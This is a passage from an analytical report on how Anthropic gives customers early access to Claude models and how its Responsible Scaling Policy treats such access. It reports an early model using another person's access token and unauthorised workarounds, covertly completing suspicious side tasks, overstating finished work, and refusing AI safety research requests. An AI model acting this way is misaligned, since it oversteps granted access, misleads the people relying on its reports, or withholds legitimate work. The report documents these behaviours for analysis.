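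### Days or weeks?

The partners in Anthropic's first test programme had Claude for months before March 2023. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing a "tight" window of days, in which customers clear their calendars and set up war rooms. A company could hardly drop its other work like this for a month. The details about Opus 4.6 fit Anthropic's description. At bolt.new, for example, the testers had a shared document full of trial applications and comments by the end of the first day.

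One early-access customer told Anthropic that they had put Opus 5 in charge of several programming environments "over one weekend". The model launched on Friday, 24 July 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, so the weekend was 18 and 19 July at the latest. If the customer began on the Saturday, they had access at least six days before launch.

None of the customers' longer accounts of Fable 5 shows that anyone had the model for weeks before launch, though some mention weeks. Alberti said that a jump in benchmark scores usually leads to engineers "arguing for weeks" over whether the model is really better. That argument could easily continue after launch, and Anthropic published the interview a month after Fable 5 came out. Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor, asked an Opus model to land a rocket on the moon in a space-flight simulator a few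 weeks before he gave Fable 5 the same task, but he did not say when he received Fable 5.

Anthropic's pace of releases also makes long trials less likely. Opus 5 was the fourth model in under two months, according to The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price*. Fable 5 came 12 days after Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 followed 21 days later, and Opus 5 came 24 days after that. Companies that got every model three weeks early would have been testing an unreleased model for almost the whole summer. Cursor might manage this, since it employs people to evaluate models full-time, but it would strain a company that has to take its engineers off other work.

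The best evidence for a longer period is a leak. Valletta Software's *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* (2026) reported that on 8 July a developer posted screenshots of an unknown model, "Claude Honeycomb EAP", in Cursor's model menu. The entry described it as an Anthropic research model and an early access preview. The entry vanished within hours, and Anthropic hadn't commented a week later. Valletta sells software development services and worked from other people's screenshots, so its post is weak evidence, although it carefully separated the sighting from the guesses about it.

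Valletta thought Honeycomb was probably Opus 5, partly because the menu entry mentioned "safety fallbacks", which it took to mean that an older model takes over when a request looks dangerous. Opus 5 did launch with such a system, but Fable 5 had worked the same way since June, so the feature doesn't identify the model. Sonnet 5 was already public and on the same menu, and Opus 5 was the next Claude model to launch. So if the screenshots were genuine and Anthropic ever released Honeycomb, Cursor had it in its system at least sixteen days before the public did, whichever model it was. If Honeycomb was Fable 5.1, the gap was almost eight weeks.

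Honeycomb may also never have come out. Valletta pointed out that early-access models had appeared in Cursor before without reaching the public. A menu entry doesn't prove that Cursor's staff were testing the model throughout the period, or that the snapshot was close to a finished product. It is therefore plausible but unproven that Cursor had access for weeks, while the customers in Anthropic's own account had days.

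### How Windsurf lost its access

Windsurf sold a coding tool that competed with Cursor and, from February 2025, with Anthropic's Claude Code. That spring the press reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for about $3 billion, though neither company had confirmed it. When Claude 4 launched on 22 May, Windsurf said Anthropic had not given it direct access, which would have let it buy the model from Anthropic and include it in its own service. Windsurf's users could still use Claude 4 by opening an Anthropic account and entering their own API key. Developers complained to TechCrunch that this was more expensive and more complicated, Techzine reported.

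Windsurf lost much more in early June. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition owned it, reports that Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting nearly all the capacity it bought directly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the version of 3.7 that reasons at length before answering. Other suppliers could provide some capacity, but not enough to meet demand. Windsurf therefore ended direct access to these models for users on free plans and trials, and cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to attract users to that model.

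Windsurf said it had done nothing to cause this. It had told Anthropic it wanted to keep recommending Claude models, and had been willing to pay for the capacity throughout. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, called the decision disappointing, partly because of the short notice. The company also warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm many others in the industry.

Explaining the cut to Windsurf's access, Anthropic spokesperson Steve Mnich told TechCrunch that the company was focusing on long-term partnerships that served developers more broadly, according to Techzine. He added that Windsurf users could still use Claude 4 with their own API key. At a TechCrunch event soon afterwards, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", as quoted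 in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, which Anthropic was working to relieve with new infrastructure from Amazon.

The two reasons are compatible. A supplier that is short of capacity has to turn away some customers who are willing to pay, and Anthropic had little wish to reserve capacity for a company that might soon belong to its main competitor. The shortage alone cannot explain why Anthropic picked Windsurf, but the expected sale does. The sale may also explain why Windsurf did not get Claude 4 at launch, depending on when Anthropic heard about it. Techzine dated the reported purchase to April, before the launch, but The Decoder wrote that the news came out only days before the June cut.

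Windsurf regained access within about six weeks. On 16 July 2025 it updated its statement to say that all paying users could use Claude Sonnet 4 directly, while free users still needed their own key. By then its sale to OpenAI had collapsed and Cognition, an established Claude customer, was taking over Windsurf. The timing supports Kaplan's main reason, though new capacity from Amazon may also have helped.

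Windsurf lost both an advantage at launch and its supply of models that had been on the market for months. The second loss is more worrying for a company that builds on Claude, because it affects the product its customers already pay for. Such a company has good reason to stay on friendly terms with Anthropic, which may make it less willing to complain publicly about an unreleased model.

### How Anthropic chooses, and where Cursor stands

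Companies that compete with Claude Code can still get new Claude models early. Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Devin and Kiro do some of the same work, and all have had Claude models early or on launch day. Cursor also develops its own models, and Alberti's team at Cognition trains some of Devin's. A link to OpenAI wasn't enough to exclude a company in May 2025, since GitHub belongs to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. Windsurf differed because it was expected to change owners.

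Many early testers have their own benchmarks, such as Harvey's BigLaw Bench, Cursor's CursorBench, Cognition's FrontierCode and Zapier's AutomationBench. Anthropic chose several companies repeatedly, including Lovable, Shopify, Cursor and Zapier, so it seems to return to a fairly stable group. Most testers are also well known in their industries and willing to be quoted. Anthropic may choose testers for these traits, but companies that tested a model and disliked it, or refused to speak publicly, would be missing from the evidence.

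Cursor is a harder test of Kaplan's principle. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, to train models. In July, SpaceX and Cursor launched Grok 4.5, a model aimed partly at coding, according to Business Today's *SpaceX buys Cursor for $60 billion*. Cursor was also among Opus 5's early-access customers that month. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, according to Cursor (2026). Anthropic thus gave an unreleased model to a company that was helping to build a competing model and was joining that model's developer.

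OpenAI took a harder line, announcing on 28 August that it would end Cursor's direct access to its models on 12 November because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. OpenAI said this was the longest notice its contract allowed. Cursor's users would still be able to enter their own OpenAI key or go through a cloud company, much as Windsurf's users could in 2025. Cursor got eleven weeks' notice, compared with less than one week for Windsurf. Truell said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's traffic.

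Anthropic did the opposite after OpenAI's announcement, with Brown promising to "continue to increase compute" for Claude models in Cursor. Brown's promise is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's view that selling Claude to a competitor would be odd. It also contrasts with Anthropic's decision in January 2026 to ban developers at xAI, Musk's AI company, from using Claude. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* mentioned that ban in May.

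Anthropic, which had struggled for months to keep up with demand, rents computing capacity from SpaceX and so depends on it in a way that it never depended on OpenAI. In May, Dario Amodei said that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to eightyfold. Cutting off Cursor could upset SpaceX, and would also push many programmers towards other models. Either would be commercial reason enough to keep selling to Cursor, though Anthropic has not given either as its reason.

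Brown promised capacity for Claude in Cursor but did not mention unreleased models. Almost any company can pay to use a released model, including SpaceX's engineers if they go through a cloud service. Early access would let the owner of Grok study Claude's strengths and weaknesses before the rest of the market could. Anthropic could therefore stop giving Cursor models before launch and still treat it as a favoured customer afterwards.

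## What happens between first customer access and launch?

The best-documented early-access period is that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched on 5 February 2026. Four days later, Anthropic described how Harvey, bolt.new, Shopify and Lovable had tested it. Because Anthropic wrote the account and chose the companies and examples, it is better evidence of how customers test a model than of how well the model performed.

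### How four companies tested Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic doesn't say how much notice the customers had or what terms they agreed to, although teams that cleared their calendars presumably had some warning. All four companies had tests, tools or staff ready when the model arrived. A company without them would have spent much of the short access period preparing.

Harvey tested Opus 4.6 on BigLaw Bench, its own benchmark of legal work, while experienced lawyers tried the model on legal tasks. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass 90%, scoring 90.2% overall with full marks on 40% of the tasks. If every task counts equally, it averaged about 84% on the rest. One of Harvey's lawyers called its answer "smart and analytical", but that was based on a single query, and Anthropic did not report what the lawyers thought of the weaker answers.

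At bolt.new, testers set up a Slack channel but held back their first impressions to avoid influencing one another. The company's automated tests covered bug fixing, understanding of existing code, and the quality and look of the applications the model built. Staff also tried the model by hand. One developer gave it a faulty chart that the previous model had failed to repair in more than five attempts. Opus 4.6 found the cause on the first try. The program was sending eight searches at once to HubSpot, a customer database service, while other requests bypassed the code meant to limit their rate.

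Lovable also combined benchmarks for design and complex tasks with what its engineers call "vibe checks", in which they build applications with the new model to get a feel for it. Alexandre Pesant, its engineering lead, returned to a side project on subway maps and route planning that earlier models had failed at, and Opus 4.6 got further than they had. Retrying old failures can reveal improvements, but not tasks that the old model did well and the new one gets wrong.

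Shopify's engineers used Opus 4.6 in planning loops they had already built around Claude, in which the model repeatedly revises a plan. Ben Lafferty had it translate a large library of code from TypeScript to Ruby. The model first wrote an adapter so it could check the Ruby version against the library's existing tests, then translated almost everything in one go. Lafferty's trial is the most convincing of the hands-on examples because those tests didn't depend on anyone's impression of the new model.

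Pesant described early access as a "race to discover the new rough edges". Anthropic admitted one in its launch announcement for Opus 4.6, which could think for too long about simple tasks, making them slower and more expensive. The company advised users to lower the model's effort setting from high to medium when this happened. It is not clear whether early customers had complained about this.

### Adapting the product to the model

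Companies that sell products built on Claude must also decide whether to offer the new model on launch day. Cursor prepares mostly by working on its harness, the software that gives a model instructions, tools and relevant files. Heule and Katz write in *Continually improving our agent harness* that the company starts from the harness of the most similar existing model. It runs benchmarks to find where the new model gets confused, has staff use the model, and keeps adjusting the harness until they are satisfied.

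Many of the adjustments are small. Claude models, for example, were trained to edit a file by replacing one string of text with another, while OpenAI's models were trained to write a list of changes. Each can use the other's method but makes more mistakes and uses more reasoning, so Cursor gives each model the method it was trained on. Heule and Katz write that this tuning takes weeks, longer than the "days" in Anthropic's account. However, they are describing early access to models from every developer, and some of the work may continue after launch.

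Cognition had a bigger problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out on 29 September 2025. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. As Sonnet 4.5 approached the limit, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, sometimes with plenty of room left, according to Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). Instructions at the start of the prompt didn't stop this, so Cognition repeated them at the end. It also turned on an optional context window of a million tokens (short pieces of text) but used only 200,000 of them. With so much apparent space left, the model behaved normally.

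Cognition solved this problem in its own software and did not report that Anthropic changed the model. It wrote in its announcement that it had tested Sonnet 4.5 for "the past few days" when it added the model to Devin on launch day. The rebuilt Devin was twice as fast as the old one and scored 12% better on Cognition's tests of junior developers' work, but the company released it as a preview and kept the old version available. A product can therefore support a new model on launch day while its makers are still learning how to use it.

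### Does customers' feedback change the model?

Anthropic claims that early testers' assessments "directly shape" the version it releases. In support, it quotes Paulo Arruda, an engineer at Shopify, who said that Anthropic "listens and iterates" when his team finds a problem, but it gives no example of a complaint that led to a change. Anthropic also writes in the same account that testers inform "what version" it ships, which may mean something less than retraining. The company has several snapshots late in development, and customers' opinions could help it choose between them within a few days.

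Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.6 system card that it gave "earlier versions" of the model to a small set of customers. They mostly tested its abilities and ease of use, but they also noticed that it was sometimes more thorough and resourceful than they wanted, and that it occasionally switched to another language for no obvious reason.

Anthropic investigated the language switching. In one example, someone wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, unable to sleep and feeling like dying, and an early version of the model answered in Russian. Anthropic analysed the model's internal workings and found that it had guessed the user's native language long before it began to reply. Anthropic describes the problem only in earlier versions, so it had probably become rare or disappeared by launch. This is the best candidate for a fault that customers reported and Anthropic then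 removed, but Anthropic neither credits the customers nor describes a fix.

Faults can also become rarer on their own. An early snapshot of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to instructions from a fictional scenario in a published research paper as though it had been given them. The final model did this much less often, although Anthropic had made no change aimed at the problem.

The released model still showed this unwanted resourcefulness, which Anthropic's staff had also seen. When an employee asked Opus 4.6 to submit code to GitHub but had not logged it in, the model found and used an access token that it had identified as someone else's. Anthropic changed Claude Code to discourage such behaviour in programming. But in tests where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, it used unauthorised workarounds more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged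 them.

This complaint would have been hard to act on because customers also liked the model's initiative. Arruda asked Opus 4.6 to move something from one page into another menu and was delighted when it added details he hadn't requested. Another user might have seen the additions as a mistake.

In one documented case, feedback from a government body led to a change in the next Claude model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused some requests to help with AI safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem and tried to correct it in Opus 4.6, and reported that the refusal rate in its own tests fell from around 60% to 14%. Customers' complaints about one model may likewise improve its successor. If so, Arruda could be right that Anthropic listens, even if little changes in the last days before a launch.

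### Differences between the early and released versions

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, like those for Opus 4 and Opus 5, mostly reports on the final snapshot, but at least some early customers had an older one. Anthropic doesn't report how many versions these customers used, when they received them, or how much the versions differed from the final snapshot. Anthropic seems to have still been producing new versions less than two weeks before launch. Apollo Research, which tests models for misaligned behaviour, received an early version on 24 January and another on 26 January, ten days before launch.

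A customer's test results may not hold for the released model. Anthropic does not identify the snapshot on which Harvey measured 90.2%, so the released model could be slightly better or worse at legal work. An instruction a company adds to its product to correct a fault in the model may be unnecessary by launch, and the released model may have a fault the company has never seen.

The gap matters less for the most dangerous abilities, because Anthropic counted the scores of every snapshot it tested, as it had for Opus 4. It matters more for behaviour, because language switching affected versions that the system card's main results don't cover. The AI Security Institute, which tested an early snapshot over three working days, later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model. Anthropic reports no similar comparison for the versions its customers had.

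### Do customers test for safety or only for quality?

The four companies in Anthropic's account tested Opus 4.6 for quality. None of them described asking it for help with a weapon or trying to persuade it to break its rules.

A quality test can still reveal a safety problem. When Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on CursorBench, the highest score so far, Cursor's staff wondered whether it was cheating, according to Anthropic. They read the model's reasoning on the hardest tasks and found it was solving problems no other model had solved. Anthropic looks for this kind of cheating in its own safety evaluations, and Cursor had a commercial reason to look for it too, because its customers need code that actually works.

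Customers are best placed to find faults that only someone who knows the work well would notice. Cognition found that an earlier Opus model had completed a database migration but introduced several subtle bugs. When earlier models investigated a software failure, they often stopped at the first plausible explanation and presented it confidently, so engineers learned to ignore them. Cognition's research lead, Silas Alberti, told Anthropic that his team had been "burned" many times by models that did well on a benchmark and then failed when its engineers used them.

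Anthropic's internal tests can miss problems. A few weeks before it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic began adjusting Claude Code to offset the new model's wordiness. It added an instruction limiting final answers to 100 words, and weeks of internal tests found no loss of quality, according to InfoQ (2026). But Anthropic later examined the instruction in a postmortem on Claude Code's faults.

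Another fault in that postmortem appeared only when a user returned to a session after a long break, after which Claude Code discarded Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because the fault affected so few sessions. Both faults were in Claude Code, so customers testing the model in their own products would not have caught them. But customers use the model in many more ways than a laboratory can reproduce, and some of those uses will expose faults in the model itself.

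Coding companies are the largest group of early testers, but much of their feedback may repeat what Anthropic already knows. Anthropic tests every new model on its own work first, and its engineers write code with Claude every day. They could find many of the same faults as Cursor or Shopify, as they did with the model's search for access tokens. Harvey's lawyers know things most of Anthropic's engineers don't, so their comments may be more valuable.

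Customers are badly placed to find rare or hidden misbehaviour. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests is unlikely to appear when a small group uses a model for a few days. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6, when testers told it to carry out suspicious side tasks, was much better than earlier models at doing so without attracting attention. A customer who judged only the finished work would probably miss such side tasks.

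Anthropic got more direct evidence about safety from ordinary conversations. In the week of 26 January, it compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in what it called a "pilot external deployment", using data users had agreed to share. The conversations seem to have come from the Claude website and app. If so, some members of the public were using Opus 4.6 before its launch, alongside the business customers Anthropic describes.

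Claude models then looked for problems in the conversations that users had rated or harm filters had flagged. Users less often persuaded Opus 4.6 than Opus 4.5 to abandon its ethical limits, but Opus 4.6 more often misrepresented how much of a task it had finished. When Anthropic had both models respond to older conversations that contained such faults, Opus 4.6 reported finished work more accurately than Opus 4.5 and did about the same on ethical limits. Anthropic found no significant unexpected concerns, but it had not fully checked the automated judgements. The conflicting results suggest that the method was not yet reliable enough to compare the two models.

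## Does Anthropic's scaling policy count early access as deployment?

Until February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy is best read as counting early access as deployment. Its rules covered everyone who used a model, including Anthropic's own employees, and did not exempt customers who got it before launch. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's reporting duties have depended on whether it has "publicly deployed" or "internally deployed" a model. A model that only Harvey, Shopify and a few other customers can use fits neither term well.

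### Version 1.0: anyone who uses the model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 1.0* (2023) divides catastrophic risks into two classes. Containment risks come from merely possessing a powerful model, since someone could steal it or it could escape while staff were using it. Deployment risks come from "active use" of the model, including harm caused by people who query "an API or other public interface" and misuse by Anthropic's own staff.

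An early-access customer actively uses the model, so its requests fall under deployment risk. The policy's examples of this risk mention a "public" interface, and one that four companies can use is hardly public. But Anthropic introduced the examples with "includes", so the list need not be complete, and it would be strange to count misuse by employees but not by customers.

The wording for ASL-3 models is clearer. Anthropic promised extra measures for producing such a model's outputs "externally or internally", rather than merely training or possessing it. World-class experts would have to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each dangerous subject trying to get the model's help with a catastrophic attack, and fail. Classifiers would screen for misuse, and Anthropic or the customer would keep requests and answers for at least 30 days. These rules would have applied as soon as a lawyer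 at Harvey got an answer from an unreleased ASL-3 model. The case never arose, because Anthropic replaced version 1.0 before releasing its first ASL-3 model.

Early customers were supposed to get the same screening as everyone else, even for ordinary models. Anthropic used a classifier to spot harmful requests and answers on its website, on its API and through its distribution partners. It would consider switching the classifier off only for extremely low-risk uses that involved its own staff.

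Anthropic also provided for "tiered access" to dangerous models. A select group of vetted users could use one if they had a legitimate and beneficial purpose that required the dangerous ability, and if Anthropic could grant access safely and with enough oversight. Its example was a small group of cancer researchers whose organisations had committed to strong security. Most early-access customers did not need a dangerous ability. Shopify, for example, was translating a code library. But Anthropic listed tiered access among its deployment measures, so limiting a model to a few chosen users did not by itself exempt it from the rules.

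Under a separate rule for distribution partners, Anthropic would check their contracts against the policy, and each contract had to bind the partner to the same or similar safety measures. The rules on automated detection also covered "internal usage within Anthropic or its distribution partners". A cloud engineer preparing a new model for sale therefore counted as an internal user, much like an Anthropic employee. The policy did not treat companies that built products on Claude, such as Notion and Quora, this way.

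Version 1.0 did not require a new test of every model before a customer used it. Anthropic tied testing to training, with tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the model without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic aimed to design the tests so that a model triggered a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. A model just below that threshold could then grow fourfold before the next test and still have only about two-thirds of the dangerous amount. Anthropic could therefore have given a customer a model between scheduled tests without breaking its testing schedule, however one defines deployment.

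Anthropic did expect its partners to have access only to tested models, however. In planning for a possible pause in training, it promised partners continued access to their current models, which would have "previously passed safety evaluations". It also promised to publish test results after deployment "where possible", sometimes with a delay, but set no deadline. Publishing them at launch would have met that promise even if deployment had begun weeks earlier with the first customer.

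### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: customers, employees and trusted users

The October 2024 rewrite set different safeguards for different settings, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). Systems open to everyone still had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to get around the safeguards. Internal use, safety testing and "deployments to sufficiently trusted users" instead required access controls and monitoring.

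Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came out, has the clearest statement of who is covered. Its Deployment Standards are meant to ensure safe use by "external users (i.e., our users and customers)" and by internal users (employees). Version 2.1 has the same wording. Harvey and Cognition are customers, and Anthropic did not limit the phrase to customers who get access after launch.

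This defines a set of safeguards, though, not the point at which deployment begins. The glossary in Appendix A has twelve entries, including one for FLOPs (the arithmetic operations used to measure computing power), but none for deployment.

For models under ASL-2, the safeguards were a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and ways to report dangerous answers. All of these can work from a customer's first day. Anthropic also promised a model card for each significant new model, but didn't say when it would publish the card. Since it does so at launch, early-access customers use the model before its card is available.

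Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 Deployment Standard to models that crossed the lower of its two weapons thresholds. A model that crossed only the AI research threshold needed stricter security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals, but no stricter deployment safeguards. The Deployment Standard had seven criteria, and Anthropic limited the one on red-teaming to "generally accessible systems". An early-access model isn't generally accessible, so Anthropic could arguably give it to customers before meeting that criterion. The criteria on layered defences, quick repair and monitoring had no such limit.

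Under the sixth criterion, Anthropic had to establish when it could give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, and to show that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". It suggested vetting the users, securing their access, monitoring them, keeping logs and preparing for incidents. An early-access customer would have needed this exception only if their copy lacked some safeguards, such as the weapons classifiers, and Anthropic would then have had to do the vetting first. Anthropic mentions no reduced safeguards in its account of the Opus 4.6 trials, so those customers probably had the usual protections.

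The seventh criterion covered third-party environments. If a partner ran the model on its own systems, with different safeguards, Anthropic had to document how the model still met the other criteria. This applies most obviously to cloud companies, but it could also apply to an early customer who hosted the model. Most customers presumably send their requests to Anthropic's servers.

Under versions 2.1 and 2.2, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. That meant either at least four times the effective compute in areas relevant to risk, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. If the model qualified, staff tested it thoroughly, ideally within about a month, and wrote a Capability Report that included recommendations on deployment. Otherwise, Anthropic required no further testing. After the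 report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. If they chose to deploy, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". A model that needed ASL-3 went through the same steps again, with a report on its safeguards.

The board and the Trust had a right to be informed of the decision but could not veto it. If deployment began with the first customer, they should have received the reports before Harvey or Shopify received Opus 4.6. If it began at launch, customers could have been using the model for days before the board heard about the decision.

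Anthropic's rule on storage suggests that it did not intend every sentence in its policy to be taken literally. It wrote that it could "deploy or store" a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the right safeguards. But nobody can test a model without storing it, so the rule only makes sense with some allowance for the month of testing. The argument that this allowance also covered customers' use is weak, because testing the model does not require Lovable to build applications with it.

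The other exception was for safeguards that weren't ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures, such as blocking certain answers or passing a dangerous subject to a weaker model, if these gave the same assurance as ASL-3. If no such measure was good enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy" the model until it met the standard.

Publication depended more clearly on how many people had the model. Anthropic promised summaries of its reports "when we deploy a model". In a footnote, it said that if it did not deploy a model publicly but went ahead with "training or limited deployments", it would probably give evaluation details to a US government body instead. Early access fits that description, but the footnote seems aimed mainly at models that Anthropic might never release. When early access comes only a few days before launch, the public gets the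 summaries soon anyway.

### Version 3: publicly or internally deployed

Version 3.0 replaced most of these steps with Risk Reports, and "deployed" now mainly determines which models a report must cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires each report to cover every "publicly deployed" model, as well as any "internally deployed" model that could pose significant risks beyond those of "our public models". Reports must always cover internal models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

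Anthropic has two further duties between Risk Reports. When it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis, for example in the system card. When it decides that an internal model poses greater risks, it must publish such a discussion within 30 days.

Anthropic did not define either kind of deployment. Customers are not internal users in the ordinary sense, and Anthropic had used that term for its employees in version 2.2. "Our public models" most naturally means models that the public can use. Anthropic included no third category for models available only to selected customers.

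Anthropic's staff also use new models before launch, which narrows the gap. A model in early access is usually also deployed internally, so the 30-day deadline applies if Anthropic judges the model risky enough. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that judgement, not when the first customer gets access. An early-access period of a few days would end long before the deadline, and the system card would probably appear before it too.

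A model can also reach the public through a customer's product before Anthropic launches it, as Claude did through Poe in February 2023. Under version 3.0, such a model would very likely count as publicly deployed, even though Anthropic itself had not opened it to the public.

Anthropic has since changed when it must report on an internal model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compares the model's risks with those of models "covered by a prior Risk Report" rather than those of public models. If a Risk Report had already covered a restricted model stronger than anything on general sale, Anthropic would now have to report on a new internal model only if it posed greater risks than the restricted one. The change took effect on 2 April 2026, the same month Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The version's changelog lists three changes, which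 Anthropic describes as mostly clarifications, and also mentions minor edits for style or clarity. This change is not among the three.

Anthropic listed no changes related to deployment for version 3.2. For version 3.3, it listed a refined approach to reports on individual models and "minor terminology changes", without naming the terms.

Version 3.4 still doesn't define either kind of deployment, and its test for internal models is narrower in one respect. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, the test covered risks linked to any of the capability thresholds, including those for weapons. In version 3.4, an internal model requires a report only for risks from misalignment or automated research. This makes sense for a model that only employees use, but less sense if outside customers also have it, because a greater ability to help with weapons does not by itself require a report until Anthropic publicly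 deploys the model.

Version 3.4 also introduced a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before Anthropic publishes a Risk Report. The report has to cover only models deployed by that date. Suppose the coverage date is 1 September and Anthropic publishes the report on 30 September. Early-access customers get a new model on 28 August, and the public gets it on 3 September. If early access counts as public deployment, the report must cover the model. Otherwise, unless the model qualifies through internal use, Anthropic can leave it for the next report, up to six months later. Readers might still get an analysis sooner, because Anthropic must analyse a significantly more capable model when it deploys it publicly.

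The safeguards depend less on these categories. Under versions 3.0 to 3.4, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the first set and "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". Anthropic also recommends that developers make a strong argument that people using their "product surfaces" will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. An early customer's connection to Claude is presumably a product surface, whether or not the model is public. Anthropic no longer states that the controls on trusted users must give equivalent assurance. But if a Risk Report describes those controls, Anthropic must either follow the description or report noteworthy changes.

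Version 3 is much looser about when risk reporting must happen, since Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves deployment decisions on the basis of risk assessments, but Anthropic no longer requires a completed report on a particular model before outsiders can use it. The board and the Trust hear about a Risk Report promptly after the chief executive and the officer approve it. The board and the Trust must approve it themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

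Each Risk Report must also review any past decisions to use risky models internally that earlier reports did not cover. Anthropic made no similar promise about decisions to give customers early access.

| Version | Are outside customers covered? | Are trusted users treated separately? | Must evaluation come first? | What does Anthropic publish, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Yes, as users of the model | Yes, vetted users who need a dangerous ability | Red-teaming for ASL-3 models; other tests follow the training schedule | Test results after deployment, where possible |
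| 2.0 | Yes, with safeguards that depend on the setting | Yes, access controls and monitoring replace intensive red-teaming | Yes, a case that the model is far enough below the thresholds | Overviews of its reports on a public page |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | Yes, "users and customers" | Yes, if other controls give equivalent assurance | Yes, for notably more capable models | Summaries at deployment; for limited deployments, probably details to the US government instead |
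| 3.0 and 3.1 | By safeguards, apparently; by reporting, only if the model is "publicly deployed" | Yes, exemptions from classifiers | No fixed order | Risk Report every three to six months; analysis of a much more capable model at public deployment; 30 days for riskier internal models |
| 3.2 and 3.3 | No change listed | No change listed | No change listed | 3.3 refines the rules for reports on individual models |
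| 3.4 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 | No fixed order | As in 3.0, but with a coverage date and without weapons risks in the test for internal models |

The entries for versions 2.0, 3.2 and 3.3 follow Anthropic's changelog.

### Three ways to read the policy

Anthropic's scaling policy can be read as counting any use of a model outside the company as deployment, and much of its wording supports this. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to "halt further deployment to new customers" if a model on offer proved more dangerous than expected. This wording implies that deployment begins when the first customer gets access. In version 2.2, Anthropic considered "phased deployments" for models with advanced hacking skills, and an early phase with few users would still be a deployment. Even in version 3, it writes of AI systems "deployed within government", which can hardly mean systems open to everyone.

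A strict version of this reading is hard to reconcile with outside safety testing. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that its final assessment should include findings from partner organisations and external evaluators where available. The UK's AI Security Institute could not contribute if nobody outside Anthropic could use the model until the assessment was finished. The strict reading therefore needs an exception for testers. The October 2024 changelog partly provides one by allowing safety testing under access controls and monitoring.

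A second reading is that deployment means general availability. The best support for it is the phrase "publicly deployed" in version 3, along with Anthropic's habit of using "public models" for the same thing. The phrase "public deployments" in the March 2023 strategy statement also fits. But the wording of the earlier versions counts against this reading. If every deployment were public, Anthropic would have had no reason to write about limited ones, or to restrict its red-teaming rule to generally accessible systems. Under version 2.2, the reading would also have the odd result that, before launch day, the rules would protect against misuse by Anthropic's own employees but not by customers.

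General availability is hard to define. The dispute over Mythos Preview is partly about whether a model counts as public when only approved organisations can use it. In that case, the period before a public launch was much longer than a few days.

The third reading treats early access as a kind of safety testing, which Anthropic put under the softer rule in October 2024. But customers mostly test for quality, even if they sometimes notice unsafe behaviour. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the policy mention the softer rule for safety testing only in the changelog, not among the seven ASL-3 criteria. Even under this reading, Anthropic would still need access controls and monitoring, because the softer rule requires them.

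For versions 2.0 to 2.2, early access most closely fits the phrase that follows safety testing in the changelog, "deployments to sufficiently trusted users". On that reading, early access was small-scale deployment. Anthropic had to give the board and the Trust its decision beforehand and had to control and monitor the customers' use, but it could leave the hardest red-teaming and the published summaries until launch. The weak point of this reading is whether the customers were "sufficiently trusted". Anthropic chooses well-known companies, which is a reason to trust them, but it has not published its criteria for deciding which early-access customers are trusted enough.

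The wording of version 3 better supports the second reading, that early access does not trigger the duties attached to public deployment. A model that four companies are trying out is not public in the everyday sense, and Anthropic could have written "externally deployed" if it had meant any outsider. This reading does not extend to the safeguards, because the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections does not depend on whether a model is publicly deployed. The difference hardly matters to the public if early access lasts a few days, but if it lasts several months, outsiders could be using a model's dangerous abilities before the public learns of them.

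### Who decides what the words mean

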